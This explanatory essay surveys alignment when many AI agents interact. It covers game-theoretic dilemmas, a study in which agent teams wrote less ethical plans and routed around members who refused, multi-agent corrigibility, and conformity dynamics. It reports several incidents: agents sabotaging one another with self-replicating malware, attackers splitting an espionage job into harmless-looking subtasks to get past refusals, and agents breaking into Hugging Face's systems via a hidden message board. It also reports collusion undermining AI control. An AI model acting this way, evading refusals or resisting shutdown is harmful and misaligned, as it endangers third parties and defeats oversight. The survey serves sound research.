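# Aligning AI with society when many AI systems interact with many people

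## What does it mean to align AI with a whole society?

AI alignment is the problem of making an AI system behave well by the values of a person, an institution or humanity as a whole. Critch and Krueger (2020) define it in roughly these words in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, and observe that most technical work up to then had dealt with a single system serving a single person. That case does not describe humanity, because people want different things and some of them now use their own AI systems to get them.

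An AI agent is an AI system that takes actions over many steps towards a goal, using tools or messages. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) describes current agents as a large language model (a program that learns from text to produce more text) joined to software that lets it plan a step, act through tools such as a web browser, observe the result and start again. An agent's principal is the person or organisation it acts for. Individual alignment means that one AI system behaves as its specification or its principal intends. Collective alignment means that a group of interacting AI systems produces outcomes that meet a standard somebody must state for the group.

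One of the main methods for individual alignment is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, which trains a model to give answers that human raters prefer. The developer has the model write two answers to the same prompt, and a rater picks the better one. The developer uses many thousands of these choices to train a second model, the reward model, which scores each answer. In the usual formula, the chance that a rater prefers answer A to answer B is 1 / (1 + e^−(a − b)), where a and b are the two answers' scores. The developer then adjusts the language model until its answers score higher, normally with a penalty for drifting too far from where it started. For agents, developers now add training on tasks whose results a program can check. RLHF combines the raters' preferences into a single score, so a person who would have chosen differently from most of them has little effect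 on the result. The reward model is also fixed, and Trivedi, Jaques and colleagues (2026) stress in *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative* that it does not respond when the system improves, whereas people, companies and other AI systems do.

### One person or many, one system or many

Critch and Krueger treat the use of AI as delegation and sort cases first by the number of principals, whom they call "stakeholders", and then by the number of AI systems.

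When one person uses one AI system, alignment is a problem only between the two of them. Suppose a tenant, Ana, asks an AI agent to find her a flat. She needs to understand what it will do, tell it what she wants and stop it if it goes wrong. A company can count as one person if it is united enough for the system to treat it as one, though Critch and Krueger leave open how to tell whether it is.

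When many people share one AI system, they disagree about what it should do. Suppose a town's housing office uses a single system to allocate flats. However faithfully the system serves people, it cannot give the same flat to both the family that has waited longest and the family in greatest need, so the office has to decide whose values count.

When one person uses many AI systems, the systems can affect one another. A property company might run separate agents for pricing and for repairs. Nobody disagrees about the aim, but each agent responds to the results of the other's decisions. The pricing agent may cut the rent on a flat that is empty only because the repairs agent put off fixing the boiler. These interactions can also affect safety. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) found that teams of individually aligned agents often did worse on safety goals than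 one agent alone.

When many people use many AI systems, agents with different principals compete, and one agent's success can be another principal's loss. Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) point out in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* that aligning each agent with its own principal does not prevent conflict when the principals' interests diverge. They list conflict, miscoordination and collusion as the ways in which groups of agents fail.

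Critch and Krueger expect the simplest case to turn into the most complicated one, an expectation they call the multiplicity thesis. Outsiders will want a share in the control of any powerful system, and its creators may disagree over how to use it. The creators can also make money by selling copies, and rivals have every reason to build their own. Critch and Krueger are less sure that anyone must prepare for this with new technical work. As a hopeful example, they cite the Montreal Protocol, which countries signed in 1987, 14 years after scientists discovered that certain industrial gases damage the ozone layer. As a warning, they cite the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, when competing firms' trading algorithms made the US stock market fall suddenly. They favour preparing in advance, but present this as a value judgement rather than a forecast of which example will prove the better guide.

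By mid-2026 the many-to-many case had only partly arrived. Reid and colleagues consulted marketplaces, insurers, financial firms and start-ups, and found that few organisations deliberately connected agents to one another. Coding tools were the main exception. But agents can also interact by accident, through a shared document or calendar. Reid and colleagues count agents as a multi-agent system if they can affect one another's actions or knowledge, so even agents that use the same public list of flats to let can form one.

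### Where the wider framing came from

ARCHES arrived at its four cases through a concern with human extinction. Later in 2020, *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues, 2020) broadened the question. It describes alignment as a "vertical" problem, in which a human stands above a machine and the machine should want what the human wants. If that succeeds, the two have purely common interests, which is an unusual and easy situation. "Horizontal" problems arise among several principals who all deserve consideration, and solving them involves bargaining, credible communication, trust and commitment. The paper proposes a research field for these horizontal problems.

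*What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (Critch, March 2021) tells a darker story about a "multipolar" world, where several AI-enabled powers exist side by side. Some firms adopt software that automates management, and firms that do without it fall behind. The automated firms trade more and more with one another, regulators lose track of them, and the firms eventually use up resources that humans need to live. Critch then retells the story with engineers losing their jobs before managers do. It ends the same way because competitive pressure drives the outcome, whichever company or system takes each step. He concludes that aligning or shutting down particular systems may not be enough, and that somebody must also ease the pressure.

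The story is an illustration and proves nothing by itself. Its firms pursue production for its own sake, through objectives that nobody can read, so a sceptic can say that the software was misaligned with its owners all along. To rule out that objection, a useful example has to give every principal exactly what they asked for.

### A town where AI agents set and bid for rents

Suppose a town has slightly too few flats. Every landlord has an AI agent that sets the rent and chooses among applicants, and every tenant has one that searches and bids. The landlords tell their agents to let each flat within a month at the best rent available. Ana, a tenant, tells hers to find the best flat within her budget and keep her options open until she decides. Both instructions are lawful, and no agent lies or disobeys.

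Ana's agent places refundable holds on four flats, and most other tenants' agents do the same. Flats on hold disappear from the listings, so the landlords' agents detect a surge in demand and raise rents. Some flats stay empty while the people holding them decide. After losing money on cancelled holds, the landlords' agents begin to demand large deposits and long rental records. A newcomer with a steady job but no savings now can't find a flat, even though some are vacant. The higher rents and reduced access hurt people with the least money most. Any principal who checked their own agent's log would see that it had followed instructions.

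Trivedi and colleagues imagine something similar in San Francisco in 2027, where competing reservation systems make phantom bookings at restaurants. The restaurants' own systems respond by overbooking, and restaurants that are officially full end the evening with empty tables.

Game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose, has names for the parts of this trap. In a version of the town with only two tenants, Ana and Ben, each tenant's agent can hold one flat or several. If both agents hold one, each tenant ends up $400 a month better off than without a flat. An agent that holds several gives its own tenant $100 worth of extra choice and costs the other tenant $200 through higher rent and fewer flats to see. These figures are invented. Ana's result comes first in each cell.

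| | Ben's agent holds one | Ben's agent holds several |
|---|---|---|
| **Ana's agent holds one** | 400, 400 | 200, 500 |
| **Ana's agent holds several** | 500, 200 | 300, 300 |

Ana does better if her agent holds several flats, whether Ben's agent holds one (she gets 500 instead of 400) or several (300 instead of 200). The same is true for Ben, so both agents hold several and each tenant gets 300. This is a Nash equilibrium, which means that no player can gain by changing only their own strategy.

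An outcome is Pareto efficient if no available alternative would make somebody better off without making anybody worse off. The equilibrium is not Pareto efficient, since both tenants would be better off with 400 each. This is a social dilemma, a situation in which each party's best choice leaves everyone worse off than cooperation would. The dilemma comes from the $200, which is an externality, an effect of a decision on someone other than the person who makes it. Ana's agent counts the $100 she gains but has no reason to count what Ben loses.

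Making the agents more obedient will not help. If Ana's agent alone held back, she would drop from 300 to 200, so the better it serves her, the more reliably it will hold several flats. She would gain from a binding agreement between the two agents, or from a town rule against multiple holds. This is why Dafoe and colleagues include commitments and institutions among the main things that cooperation requires. They also have some grounds for optimism, because there are 144 distinct kinds of two-player games with two choices each, classified only by how the players rank the outcomes, and in the overwhelming majority the players have at least some common interest. However, this count doesn't show how often each kind of game occurs in real situations.

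Efficiency is also a weak standard for a town. The outcome in which Ana gets 500 and Ben gets 200 is Pareto efficient, because any change that helps Ben hurts Ana, but few people would call it fair. If landlords profit from the higher rents, a return to single holds makes them worse off, so the outcome that is bad for both tenants may count as efficient for the town as a whole. Collective alignment therefore needs a standard that explicitly covers rents, fairness and access.

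Software already helps to set rents in the United States. In a lawsuit, renters alleged that landlords shared private data on rents and occupancy through pricing software from a company called RealPage, and used its recommendations to push rents above competitive levels. On 15 October 2026 a federal court gave final approval to settlements worth $359.9 million with 41 landlords and managers, according to IBTimes UK's *Paid Rent Between 2018 and 2025?*; payments are based on assumed overcharges of 2 to 13 per cent, depending on the market. The landlords deny wrongdoing, the court has not ruled on the allegations, and the claims against RealPage continue. The case is only a loose parallel to the town, where each agent works separately, because the renters' complaint was about many landlords feeding data to one vendor.

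### Measuring misalignment in a population

In the payoff table, Ana's and Ben's goals are already given. For a whole town, we first need to find out how much people's goals conflict. *Quantifying Misalignment Between Agents* (Kierans, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) defines misalignment on a given matter as the probability that two different members of a population, chosen at random, hold incompatible goals. The members can be people, AI agents or a mixture. The paper adapts the idea from a 2017 model of public controversy.

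Suppose a town disagrees about who should get a scarce flat. Half the residents say the highest bidder, 30 per cent say the household that has waited longest, and 20 per cent say the household in greatest need. Each rule excludes the others. Two residents chosen at random agree with probability 0.5² + 0.3² + 0.2² = 0.38, so they disagree with probability 0.62.

That figure holds for a large population. The exact formula rules out drawing the same person twice. For *n* members, of whom *n*₁, *n*₂ and *n*₃ hold the three goals, it is

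misalignment = 2(*n*₁*n*₂ + *n*₁*n*₃ + *n*₂*n*₃) / (*n*(*n* − 1)).

For 100 people this gives 6,200 / 9,900, or about 0.626, and for ten people 62 / 90, or about 0.689. Kierans and colleagues put the maximum for *k* evenly held goals at (*k* − 1)/*k*, which is two thirds here. The ten-person figure is higher than that, and three people with three different goals score 1, so the stated maximum is a limit for large populations, though the difference is negligible in a group the size of a town.

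The full version allows for partial conflict, on a scale from 0 to 1, and for how much people care about each matter. It multiplies each pair's conflict by the square root of the product of their two weights for the matter, then averages over all the matters. In one example, a customer, a retailer and the retailer's recommendation system score 0.09 on groceries, where all three gain from a quick order, and 0.42 on household goods, where the system profits from impulse purchases that the customer regrets. The average is 0.26. Kierans and colleagues chose the conflicts and weights themselves, so the example illustrates the arithmetic and doesn't measure any real shop. It also shows that whether a system is aligned depends on whom it is supposed to be aligned with and on which matter.

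One weakness of the score is that it draws every member with equal probability, so a landlord with 500 flats counts as much as a lodger. The score also depends heavily on how the goals are worded. Suppose Ana and Ben both want a good flat at a low rent. They score 0, because the formula assigns no conflict to two people with the same goal, even though their agents face a social dilemma. If their goals are instead worded as "Ana gets the flat by the station" and "Ben gets the flat by the station", they score 1.

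## If every AI system is aligned, is the group aligned?

A property of agents "composes" if it carries over to any group they form. For example, if no agent in a group has any means of sending money, the group can't send money either, however its members cooperate. Individual alignment didn't compose in the town of flat-hunters, but that example used invented payoffs and agents with different principals, so it doesn't show how real systems behave or what happens when all the agents work for the same person.

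### Miscoordination, conflict and collusion

Hammond and colleagues sort the failures of groups by what the agents are trying to achieve and by whether anybody wants them to cooperate.

Miscoordination happens when agents share a goal but fail to act together to achieve it. Hammond and colleagues trained two copies of GPT-3.5, an early OpenAI language model, on the driving rules of different countries. One learned to make way for emergency vehicles by moving right, as in the United States, and the other by moving left, as in India. The models failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulations, compared with 2 of 40 without this training. Each model followed a sensible rule, and both aimed to let the vehicle through. GPT-3.5 is now out of date, and Hammond and colleagues expect this kind of failure to become rarer as AI systems get better at communicating and at reasoning about one another.

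Conflict is failure among agents whose goals differ but partly overlap. Hammond and colleagues use the word for any outcome in such a case that is not Pareto efficient, so it covers Ana and Ben's wasted holds as well as wars. Anderson (2026), in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, describes a case at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. Researchers there had several agents work on the same code but told them to convert it into different programming languages. The agents tried to shut one another down, and some escalated to sabotage with self-replicating malware.

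Collusion is cooperation that someone has good reason to prevent. For example, investigators found that German petrol stations' profit margins rose after stations began to adopt self-adjusting pricing algorithms in 2017. Collusion also matters for safety because several methods of controlling AI use one system to check or compete with another, and these methods fail if the two systems cooperate.

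Hammond and colleagues also name seven risk factors that can lead to these failures, largely regardless of the agents' goals. Information asymmetries, where some agents know things that others don't, make bluffing possible and bargaining harder. Network effects let a small error in one agent spread to many. Selection pressures favour whichever agents win customers, even if they win by being ruthless. Destabilising dynamics are feedback loops among agents that keep adapting to one another, as in the flash crash of 2010. Problems of commitment and trust arise when agents can't make promises that others can rely on. Emergent agency means a group acquires abilities or goals that none of its members has. Multi-agent security covers the new opportunities that groups of agents give attackers. Hammond and colleagues don't claim the list is complete, and several factors can contribute to the same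 failure.

### An AI consultancy and an AI software team

Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents*, tested directly whether the alignment of individual agents carries over to a team. Most of them work at Anthropic. They gave the same task to a single agent and to a team of agents running on the same model, so they could attribute differences in the results to the organisation. All the agents in a team worked for one client towards one goal, which ruled out conflict between principals.

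Ten of the twelve tasks went to a simulated consultancy. In each, a client requested a business plan, and the request was based on a case in which a US federal agency had taken action against a company. One such company was Volkswagen, which had cheated on emissions tests. Managers, specialists and interns emailed one another, and a communication director wrote the final proposal. The other two tasks went to a software team, where a project manager divided the work among coding agents, who needed one another's approval. One task was to build a news recommender that attracted as many views as possible while limiting misinformation. In the data for this task, false articles tended to get more views. The other task was to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Treating a patient cost eight times as much as discharging one.

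Shen and colleagues tried to make the comparison fair to the single agent. In the consultancy tasks, they gave it the team's list of roles and told it to simulate a discussion among those roles before writing. In the software tasks, they allowed it more iterations because it had more to do.

For the consultancy, seven language models from different developers graded every proposal from 1 to 7, and Shen and colleagues averaged the grades. The business grade covered qualities such as originality, practicality and savings. The ethics grade was based on Claude's constitution, the published principles that Anthropic uses to train its models, and covered matters such as discrimination, privacy and personal safety. A low ethics grade therefore means that a proposal departed from Anthropic's own principles, and Shen and colleagues don't claim that it measures ethics more broadly. The software tasks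 needed no graders because the researchers could run the finished programs and count views, false articles, costs and missed cases of sepsis.

With Claude Opus 4.1, a model from August 2025, teams of agents scored higher on business and lower on ethics than single agents. In one task, a bank wanted to earn more from customers who often refinanced their loans or paid late fees, many of them poor or from ethnic minorities. A single agent refused to target these customers and proposed ways to improve their finances, which scored 2 for business and 7 for ethics. A team proposed to find them through the postcodes of low-income areas and offer them loans with 18-month refinancing cycles. Its proposal included a plan for documenting the scheme in case regulators objected, and scored 5.5 for business and 2.5 for ethics.

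Across the ten consultancy tasks, single agents scored 2.92 points higher than teams on the ethics scale. Part of this difference arises because single agents refused more often, and refusals receive very high ethics grades. When Shen and colleagues removed all refusals, the gap was still 2.27 points, so refusals explain only about 22 per cent of it. In a task about selling painkillers, for example, the remaining proposals averaged 5.16 for single agents and 3.42 for teams.

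Language models may give high grades to cautious wording, so Shen and colleagues also paid people to rate 74 of the proposals without telling them which came from a team. The raters had to judge what would happen if a company carried out the proposal, and to give no credit for careful phrasing. On a scale from 0 to 1, they gave single agents an average of 0.72 and teams 0.38, a somewhat smaller gap than the language models' 0.85 and 0.42 for the same proposals. The raters were not ethics experts, and because only one person rated each proposal, the ratings can't show how often two people would have agreed.

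### How the teams lost sight of the rules

One cause of the gap was the division of labour. In the consultancy, agents that looked at the whole request sometimes raised ethical concerns, while those with a narrow job, such as searching the web or projecting revenue, simply did that job. An agent working alone had to consider everything and almost always took ethics into account.

In one run of the news task, one agent wrote documentation saying the team would minimise misinformation, but another wrote ranking code that moved articles up the list if they were likely to be false. As a result, 88 per cent of the team's top 50 articles were misinformation, compared with 20 per cent for a single agent. Even the single agent far exceeded the 5 per cent limit in its instructions. The team also got more views, 4.1 million against 2.7 million. The ranking code looks more like a bug than a moral compromise,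 and the failure fits Hammond and colleagues' definition of miscoordination.

Attackers can exploit the same narrow view. Anderson recounts how a hacking group used Claude to break a cyber-espionage campaign into harmless-looking subtasks, which it then gave to other Claude agents. Each of those agents could have refused the whole campaign, but none of them saw it.

The other cause was that teams worked around members who objected. When an agent in the consultancy refused to take part, the others stopped emailing it and passed their work to agents that cooperated. The agent writing the final proposal therefore received material mainly from agents that had gone along with the request, and it seldom refused. An agent working alone can stop a job by refusing, but in a team its refusal may only remove one contributor. Agents that stayed involved also tended to accommodate their colleagues, adding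 a caveat to an unethical plan instead of rejecting it. Developers train models to be helpful to users, and here that helpfulness made the agents weak critics of one another.

The agents in the software team already reviewed one another's work, which is an obvious remedy, but reviewers tended to run existing tests and approve the code. In one case, a coding agent with no instructions about misinformation devised a strategy that maximised it. The reviewing agent had itself written a more balanced algorithm, yet approved the plan without comment. Shen and colleagues also list among their contributions experiments in which simple review-based fixes failed to close the gap. They give neither a design nor results for these experiments, and their conclusion leaves remedies to future work, so this claim deserves less weight than their other findings.

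### Which teams showed a smaller gap

The title of the paper's later version says only that AI organisations "can be" less aligned, and the results for other models support that cautious wording. Claude Sonnet 4 showed gaps between working alone and working in a team about as large as those of Opus 4.1. But most of the gap disappeared with Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released in November 2025. On a scale from 0 to 1, working in a team lowered the ethics score in the consultancy by 0.48 with Opus 4.1 and by only 0.05 with Opus 4.5. In the sepsis task, the drop shrank from 0.15 to 0.01. The exception was the news task, where Opus 4.5 behaved better than Opus 4.1 both alone and in a team, but the gap did not shrink significantly. A few Opus 4.5 teams also produced proposals with very low ethics scores in tasks about a car plant and an election.

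Two OpenAI models showed no comparable gap in the consultancy, but this doesn't mean their teams were well aligned. GPT-4.1 scored low on ethics both alone and in a team, which Shen and colleagues attribute to training without a constitution like Claude's. GPT-5-mini agents worked together poorly, often failing to send emails in the right format, and their teams got worse business results than single agents.

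Changing the organisation made much less difference than changing the model. Shen and colleagues created 90 versions of the consultancy, with 3 to 16 agents arranged in hierarchies, around a central hub, in flat groups or at random. They also told some agents to ignore ethics. Versions with a larger share of these agents scored lower on ethics and higher on business, but the layout had little effect. In the software tasks with Opus 4.1, teams of two, four and eight agents scored about 0.75 to 0.85 on ethics, compared with 0.95 for a single agent.

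In a blog post about the experiment, Shen and colleagues note that some teams in the loan and sepsis tasks found solutions with a high ethics score and a moderate business score, which a client might well prefer. So the experiment doesn't show that teams must sacrifice ethics to do good business.

### Agents that accept being switched off

Another property that developers want in AI agents is corrigibility, which means that an agent allows people to oversee it, correct it and switch it off. *The Off-Switch Game*, a paper from 2017, showed why an agent might have a reason to accept this. Suppose Ana's agent has found a flat and can either sign the lease at once or ask her first. It doesn't know what the flat is really worth to her. Call that value *u*. If the agent signs at once, the expected result is the average of *u*, including the cases in which she hates the flat. If it asks, and she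 knows what she wants, she will stop it whenever *u* is negative. In symbols, asking is worth

E[max(*u*, 0)],

which can never be less than either E[*u*], the value of signing at once, or 0, the value of doing nothing. If there is a 60 per cent chance that the flat is worth $300 to her and a 40 per cent chance that it would cost her $200, signing at once is worth 0.6 × 300 − 0.4 × 200 = $100 on average. Asking is worth 0.6 × 300 = $180. The agent's uncertainty gives it a reason to leave the decision to her.

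This result depends on assumptions even for one agent. *CIRL Corrigibility is Fragile* examines three of them: that the game is played only once, that the human is rational, and that asking the human carries no penalty. Small changes to these assumptions can make the agent incorrigible.

In *The Multi-Agent Off-Switch Game*, Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond (2026) extended the off-switch game to several agents and proved that individually corrigible agents can become incorrigible as a group once each takes the others' strategies into account. They also identified conditions under which this happens.

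A simple example, which is not Agrawal and colleagues' own model, shows how a rival can change the calculation. Suppose Ben's agent is after the same flat, with the same odds and values. If both agents ask first, the landlord tosses a coin to decide which tenant gets an offer, so asking is worth half of $180, or $90, to each. If one agent signs while the other asks, signing is worth an expected $100 and asking is worth nothing. If both try to sign, the coin decides again and signing is worth an expected $50 to each. Each agent does better by signing, whatever the other does, so both sign without asking. Each tenant can then expect $50, when they could have expected $90 if both agents had asked. Neither agent has changed its goals or become less uncertain about what its principal wants, but asking now risks losing the flat to the other agent.

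Agrawal and colleagues' result means that nobody can infer a group's corrigibility from tests of its members, though some groups may still accept correction. In *On Corrigibility and Alignment in Multi Agent Games*, Dable-Heath, Vodenicharski and Bishop (2025) study two-player games in which an agent can always ask a human for supervision. They work out what an agent facing an adversary would have to believe about the game, and about how rational the human is, to remain corrigible.

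### Does alignment have to be rebuilt at every level?

In *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, Großmann (2026) concludes from findings like these that alignment has to be re-established at each level of organisation. If developers treat a model's alignment as grounds for releasing it, that alignment has to hold when the model interacts with other aligned systems. If the group needs a separate guarantee, the model's own guarantee did not carry over. Aligning the group raises the same problem at the next level, because the group will deal with people, companies and public bodies that respond to it. For example, a well-behaved team of agents might help every resident of a town file a proper objection to a building plan, and overwhelm a planning office set up to handle a few dozen letters.

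His evidence includes the experiment by Shen and colleagues, as well as work on conformity, an agent's tendency to adopt the position it sees most others hold. He also cites a finding that the order in which agents interact can change a group's decision even when the models and prompts stay the same. But he concedes that these studies define alignment in different ways, and that none established that the agents were perfectly aligned before they interacted. Shen and colleagues' single agents weren't perfect by the constitution's standard, since they averaged 5.75 out of 7 when they complied with a request. The experiments show that good behaviour by one agent in a test does not guarantee good behaviour by a team, which is a weaker claim than that alignment does not compose.

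Whether the stronger claim is true depends on what "aligned" means. If an agent is aligned when it serves its own principal, Ana and Ben's game is enough to disprove composition, and no experiment is needed. If an agent is aligned only when it never contributes to harm, even harm that arises only through what other agents do, groups of aligned agents would rarely go wrong. But each agent would have to foresee the behaviour of all the others, so this definition leaves every agent to solve the group's problem. Großmann warns against inferring misalignment from bad outcomes in this way. Anyone could then call a system misaligned once harm had occurred, and no evidence would ever count against the label.

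A developer could reply that the agents in these experiments were not trained well enough, and that better models will behave well in teams too. The results for Opus 4.5 support this. Shen and colleagues suspect that Anthropic gave it additional alignment training, because the company had tested it for safety in agentic tasks, especially those involving email. The simulated consultancy ran on email, so some of the improvement there may come from practice on similar tasks. But the gap also nearly closed in the sepsis task, which did not use email. Shen and colleagues did not test Anthropic's later models, such as Opus 5, so their results don't show whether the trend has continued.

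The reply is more convincing for teams with one principal than for agents with rival principals. Better training could teach a consultant not to ignore a colleague's objection, or a programmer to check how its code fits with the rest. But the agents competing for a flat made no mistake that training could correct, unless their developers taught them to sometimes put other people's interests ahead of their principals'. Hammond and colleagues similarly expect greater capability to reduce miscoordination, but warn that it may make conflict and collusion worse.

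Großmann adds that even very rare failures add up when many people use a system. If each of 1,000 agents has a one-in-1,000 chance of a serious failure, and the failures are independent, the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63 per cent. But copies of the same model may not fail independently. Anderson argues that when one copy goes wrong in a particular situation, others are likely to do the same, so a single event could involve many agents.

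He bases this partly on an incident in 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a security evaluation. The agents coordinated through a hidden message board, and at least one reasoned that it should continue because its peers were doing so. Anderson thinks the group made the individual agents' failures worse, but notes that agents would probably have found the board only if they were already looking for ways to cheat. OpenAI had switched off monitoring for the evaluation and was using models that were less likely to refuse hacking tasks, so the incident doesn't show what happens to a group of well-aligned agents. OpenAI believes the agents deferred to one another partly because it had trained them to work as subagents, which carry out tasks for a coordinating agent. If so, the fault lay in how each agent was trained, as the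 developer's reply would suggest, but tests of one agent at a time could easily miss it.

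## How do AI systems change one another's behaviour?

Agents in a group may act alike because they influence one another, or because they run on the same model and would have made the same choice anyway. The cause matters for preventing failures. If agents follow their peers, whoever controls what they see of those peers can steer them, but keeping agents apart won't change habits they merely share. Experiments can separate influence from similarity, but this is hard to do from records of agents at work.

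### Following the majority

In *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026) measured how AI agents influence one another when they share only their opinions. They formed groups of 50 agents that all ran on the same language model, and assigned each agent one of two opposing opinions, such as "renewable energy" or "fossil fuels". At each step they picked one agent at random, showed it a list of the other 49 agents' opinions and asked which opinion it wanted to support. Its answer became its new opinion. The agents had no memory, exchanged no arguments and did not see their own previous answer. Every agent got a new random name at each step, so none could learn to follow a particular peer.

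The researchers studied nine models and 100 pairs of opinions. Most pairs were political, but a few were trivial, such as pizza or pasta. One pair set gender self-identification against biological sex classification. When groups of 50 agents running on Gemma 3 27B, a Google model, started evenly split on this pair, they consistently moved to self-identification. When 35 of the 50 agents started in favour of biological sex classification, some runs moved to that position and others to self-identification. When 45 started in favour of it, almost every run ended with the agents agreeing on biological sex classification.

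The starting point didn't always matter. Gemma groups ended up supporting renewable energy over fossil fuels wherever they started. Groups running on Llama 3.1 8B, a smaller model from Meta, moved to self-identification from every starting point.

De Marzo and colleagues call a group misaligned if it settles on the opposite of the opinion it would reach from an even split. The group has gone against the model's own default opinion, whether or not the result is harmful. For example, a group of agents with a slight preference for tea would be misaligned if it settled on coffee.

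### When a contrary majority can last

To find the balance of opinion in a group, *m*, subtract the supporters of opinion B from the supporters of opinion A and divide by the size of the group. It runs from −1, when everyone supports B, to 1, when everyone supports A. De Marzo and colleagues found that one rule fitted almost all the models and opinions well. The probability that an agent chooses A is

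P(*m*) = ½{tanh[β(*m* + *h*)] + 1}.

The function tanh is an S-shaped curve that rises from −1 to 1, so the probability rises from 0 to 1. The number β measures how strongly the agent follows the majority. If β is 0, the agent answers at random. The number *h* is the agent's bias, which is positive if the agent leans towards A. A bias of 0.1 has the same effect as moving 5 per cent of the group from B to A.

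With β = 2 and *h* = 0.1, an agent in an evenly split group chooses A with probability 0.60. When 45 of the 50 agents support B, *m* is −0.8 and the probability falls to 0.06, because the majority outweighs the agent's bias towards A.

Physicists use the same rule in the Curie–Weiss model of magnets, in which each atom tends to line up with the average direction of the others while an outside field pulls them all one way. This let De Marzo and colleagues borrow a known result about where such a system comes to rest. If every agent chooses A with probability P, the balance of opinion moves towards P − (1 − P), which equals tanh[β(*m* + *h*)]. The group therefore stays where it is, on average, when

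*m* = tanh[β(*m* + *h*)].

With β = 2 and *h* = 0.1, this equation has three solutions, at about 0.97, −0.20 and −0.93. A group at 0.97 or −0.93 returns there after a small disturbance. A group above −0.20 drifts towards A, and a group below it drifts towards B. So if more than about 30 of the 50 agents start on B's side, the group will usually settle with about 48 supporting B, even though every member leans towards A. With a bias of 0.4, the only solution is about 0.99, so even a group that starts unanimously for B will drift to A.

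The boundary between these two cases comes from drawing both sides of the equation as graphs. The left side is a straight line with slope 1, and the right side is the S-shaped curve. A larger bias shifts the curve to the left, which brings the two negative crossings closer together until they meet and vanish. At the point where they meet, the curve just touches the line, so its slope is also 1:

β(1 − tanh²[β(*m* + *h*)]) = 1.

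At a crossing, tanh[β(*m* + *h*)] equals *m*, so this becomes β(1 − *m*²) = 1. On B's side, that gives *m* = −√(1 − 1/β). Rearranging the resting condition gives *h* = artanh(*m*)/β − *m*, where artanh is the inverse of tanh. Putting the value of *m* into this gives the threshold, the bias at which a contrary majority can no longer last:

*h_c* = √(1 − 1/β) − (1/β) artanh √(1 − 1/β).

The formula applies only if β is greater than 1. If β is 1 or less, the curve is never steeper than the line, the two cross only once, and a group with any bias ends up on the side its bias favours. For β = 2, the threshold is 0.707 − 0.441, or about 0.27, so a bias of 0.1 is below it and 0.4 is above it.

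The share of opinion pairs below the threshold was more than 60 per cent for Gemma 3 27B, about 60 per cent for a Gemini 2.5 model from Google and about 30 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-5 mini. To check the prediction, De Marzo and colleagues chose 20 pairs at random for each model and ran ten simulations of each pair, starting with a large majority against the model's bias. The threshold correctly separated the pairs on which groups stayed stuck from those on which they recovered.

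These percentages are less reliable than the rule. De Marzo and colleagues tried five wordings of the prompt and found the S-shaped curve with all of them, but β and *h* changed enough to move some pairs across the threshold. Groups of up to 500 agents followed the majority at least as strongly as smaller groups and had weaker biases, so large groups may get stuck more easily. The researchers expect the problem to grow as models improve, because larger models usually followed the majority more than smaller ones from the same family. But they compared only three families, and the difference was large in only one.

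All nine models date from 2024 or 2025, and those that could reason at length before answering had that ability switched off or set to a minimum. The only information the agents had was a list of other agents' opinions. An agent with facts about the question, or a principal who cared about the answer, might resist the majority more. No agent in the main experiment was asked for its opinion in private. De Marzo and colleagues inferred each model's bias from answers it gave when it could see its peers' opinions, so their data don't fully support their claim that every agent would pass a test taken alone.

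### Brief pressure and lasting change

Stubborn agents, which never change their position, can push a group into a new one, where it may get stuck. De Marzo and colleagues added 35 stubborn agents that supported biological sex classification to 50 ordinary Gemma agents. The ordinary agents switched sides and did not switch back after the stubborn agents left. On the energy question, the researchers added 225 stubborn agents to 50 ordinary ones, but the group returned to renewables after the stubborn agents left.

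No agent remembered anything in either case. The group's history survived only in its members' current opinions, which each agent read before answering. Physicists call this kind of dependence on past states hysteresis. For example, a magnet can stay magnetised after the field that magnetised it is gone.

The equation also predicts how many stubborn agents it takes. Let *z* be the number of stubborn agents divided by the number of ordinary ones, and let *M* be the balance of opinion across both kinds, which is what an ordinary agent sees. If all the stubborn agents support B, the group rests when

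*M* = tanh[β(*M* + *h*)] − *z*(1 + *M*).

For β = 2 and *h* = 0.1, the resting point on A's side disappears when *z* passes about 0.28, so fifteen stubborn agents are enough to turn a group of 50 against A, even if it almost unanimously supported A before. When the stubborn agents leave, the original equation applies again and the group stays near −0.93. De Marzo and colleagues found that such predictions closely matched the observed tipping points, and that in some cases a stubborn group less than a tenth the size of the ordinary one was enough to turn it.

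An attacker might not need even that many agents. Each agent responds to the opinions it sees, so a few accounts that post constantly could look like a majority. The attacker could also show a single agent an invented list of peers.

Agents can come to agree without seeing the whole group. De Marzo and colleagues cite Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (*Science Advances*, 2025) as evidence that language models build conventions through local interactions. A convention is a choice that is useful mainly because others make it too, such as which side of the road to drive on. Shared conventions could have prevented the failure described earlier, in which two models trained on different countries' rules blocked an ambulance. But a population may also settle on a convention that none of the agents' principals chose. De Marzo and colleagues also cite Flint and colleagues (2025) for the finding that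 interaction can strengthen, weaken or even reverse the biases models show individually.

### Copies of a model make the same choice

Some agents make the same choices without influencing one another. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes an experiment in which 30 agents running on the same model all started work on a computer game at the same time. Each could name its own branch, a separate line of work on the shared code, and 18 of them chose "mvp-game-loop". In a writing workshop, several agents called their first story "The Cartographer's Last Commission", although nobody had suggested a subject. When Anthropic asked each agent in a group to build something impressive, more than half chose one of two kinds of program. These agents could talk to one another, but those with similar projects still ran into similar failures.

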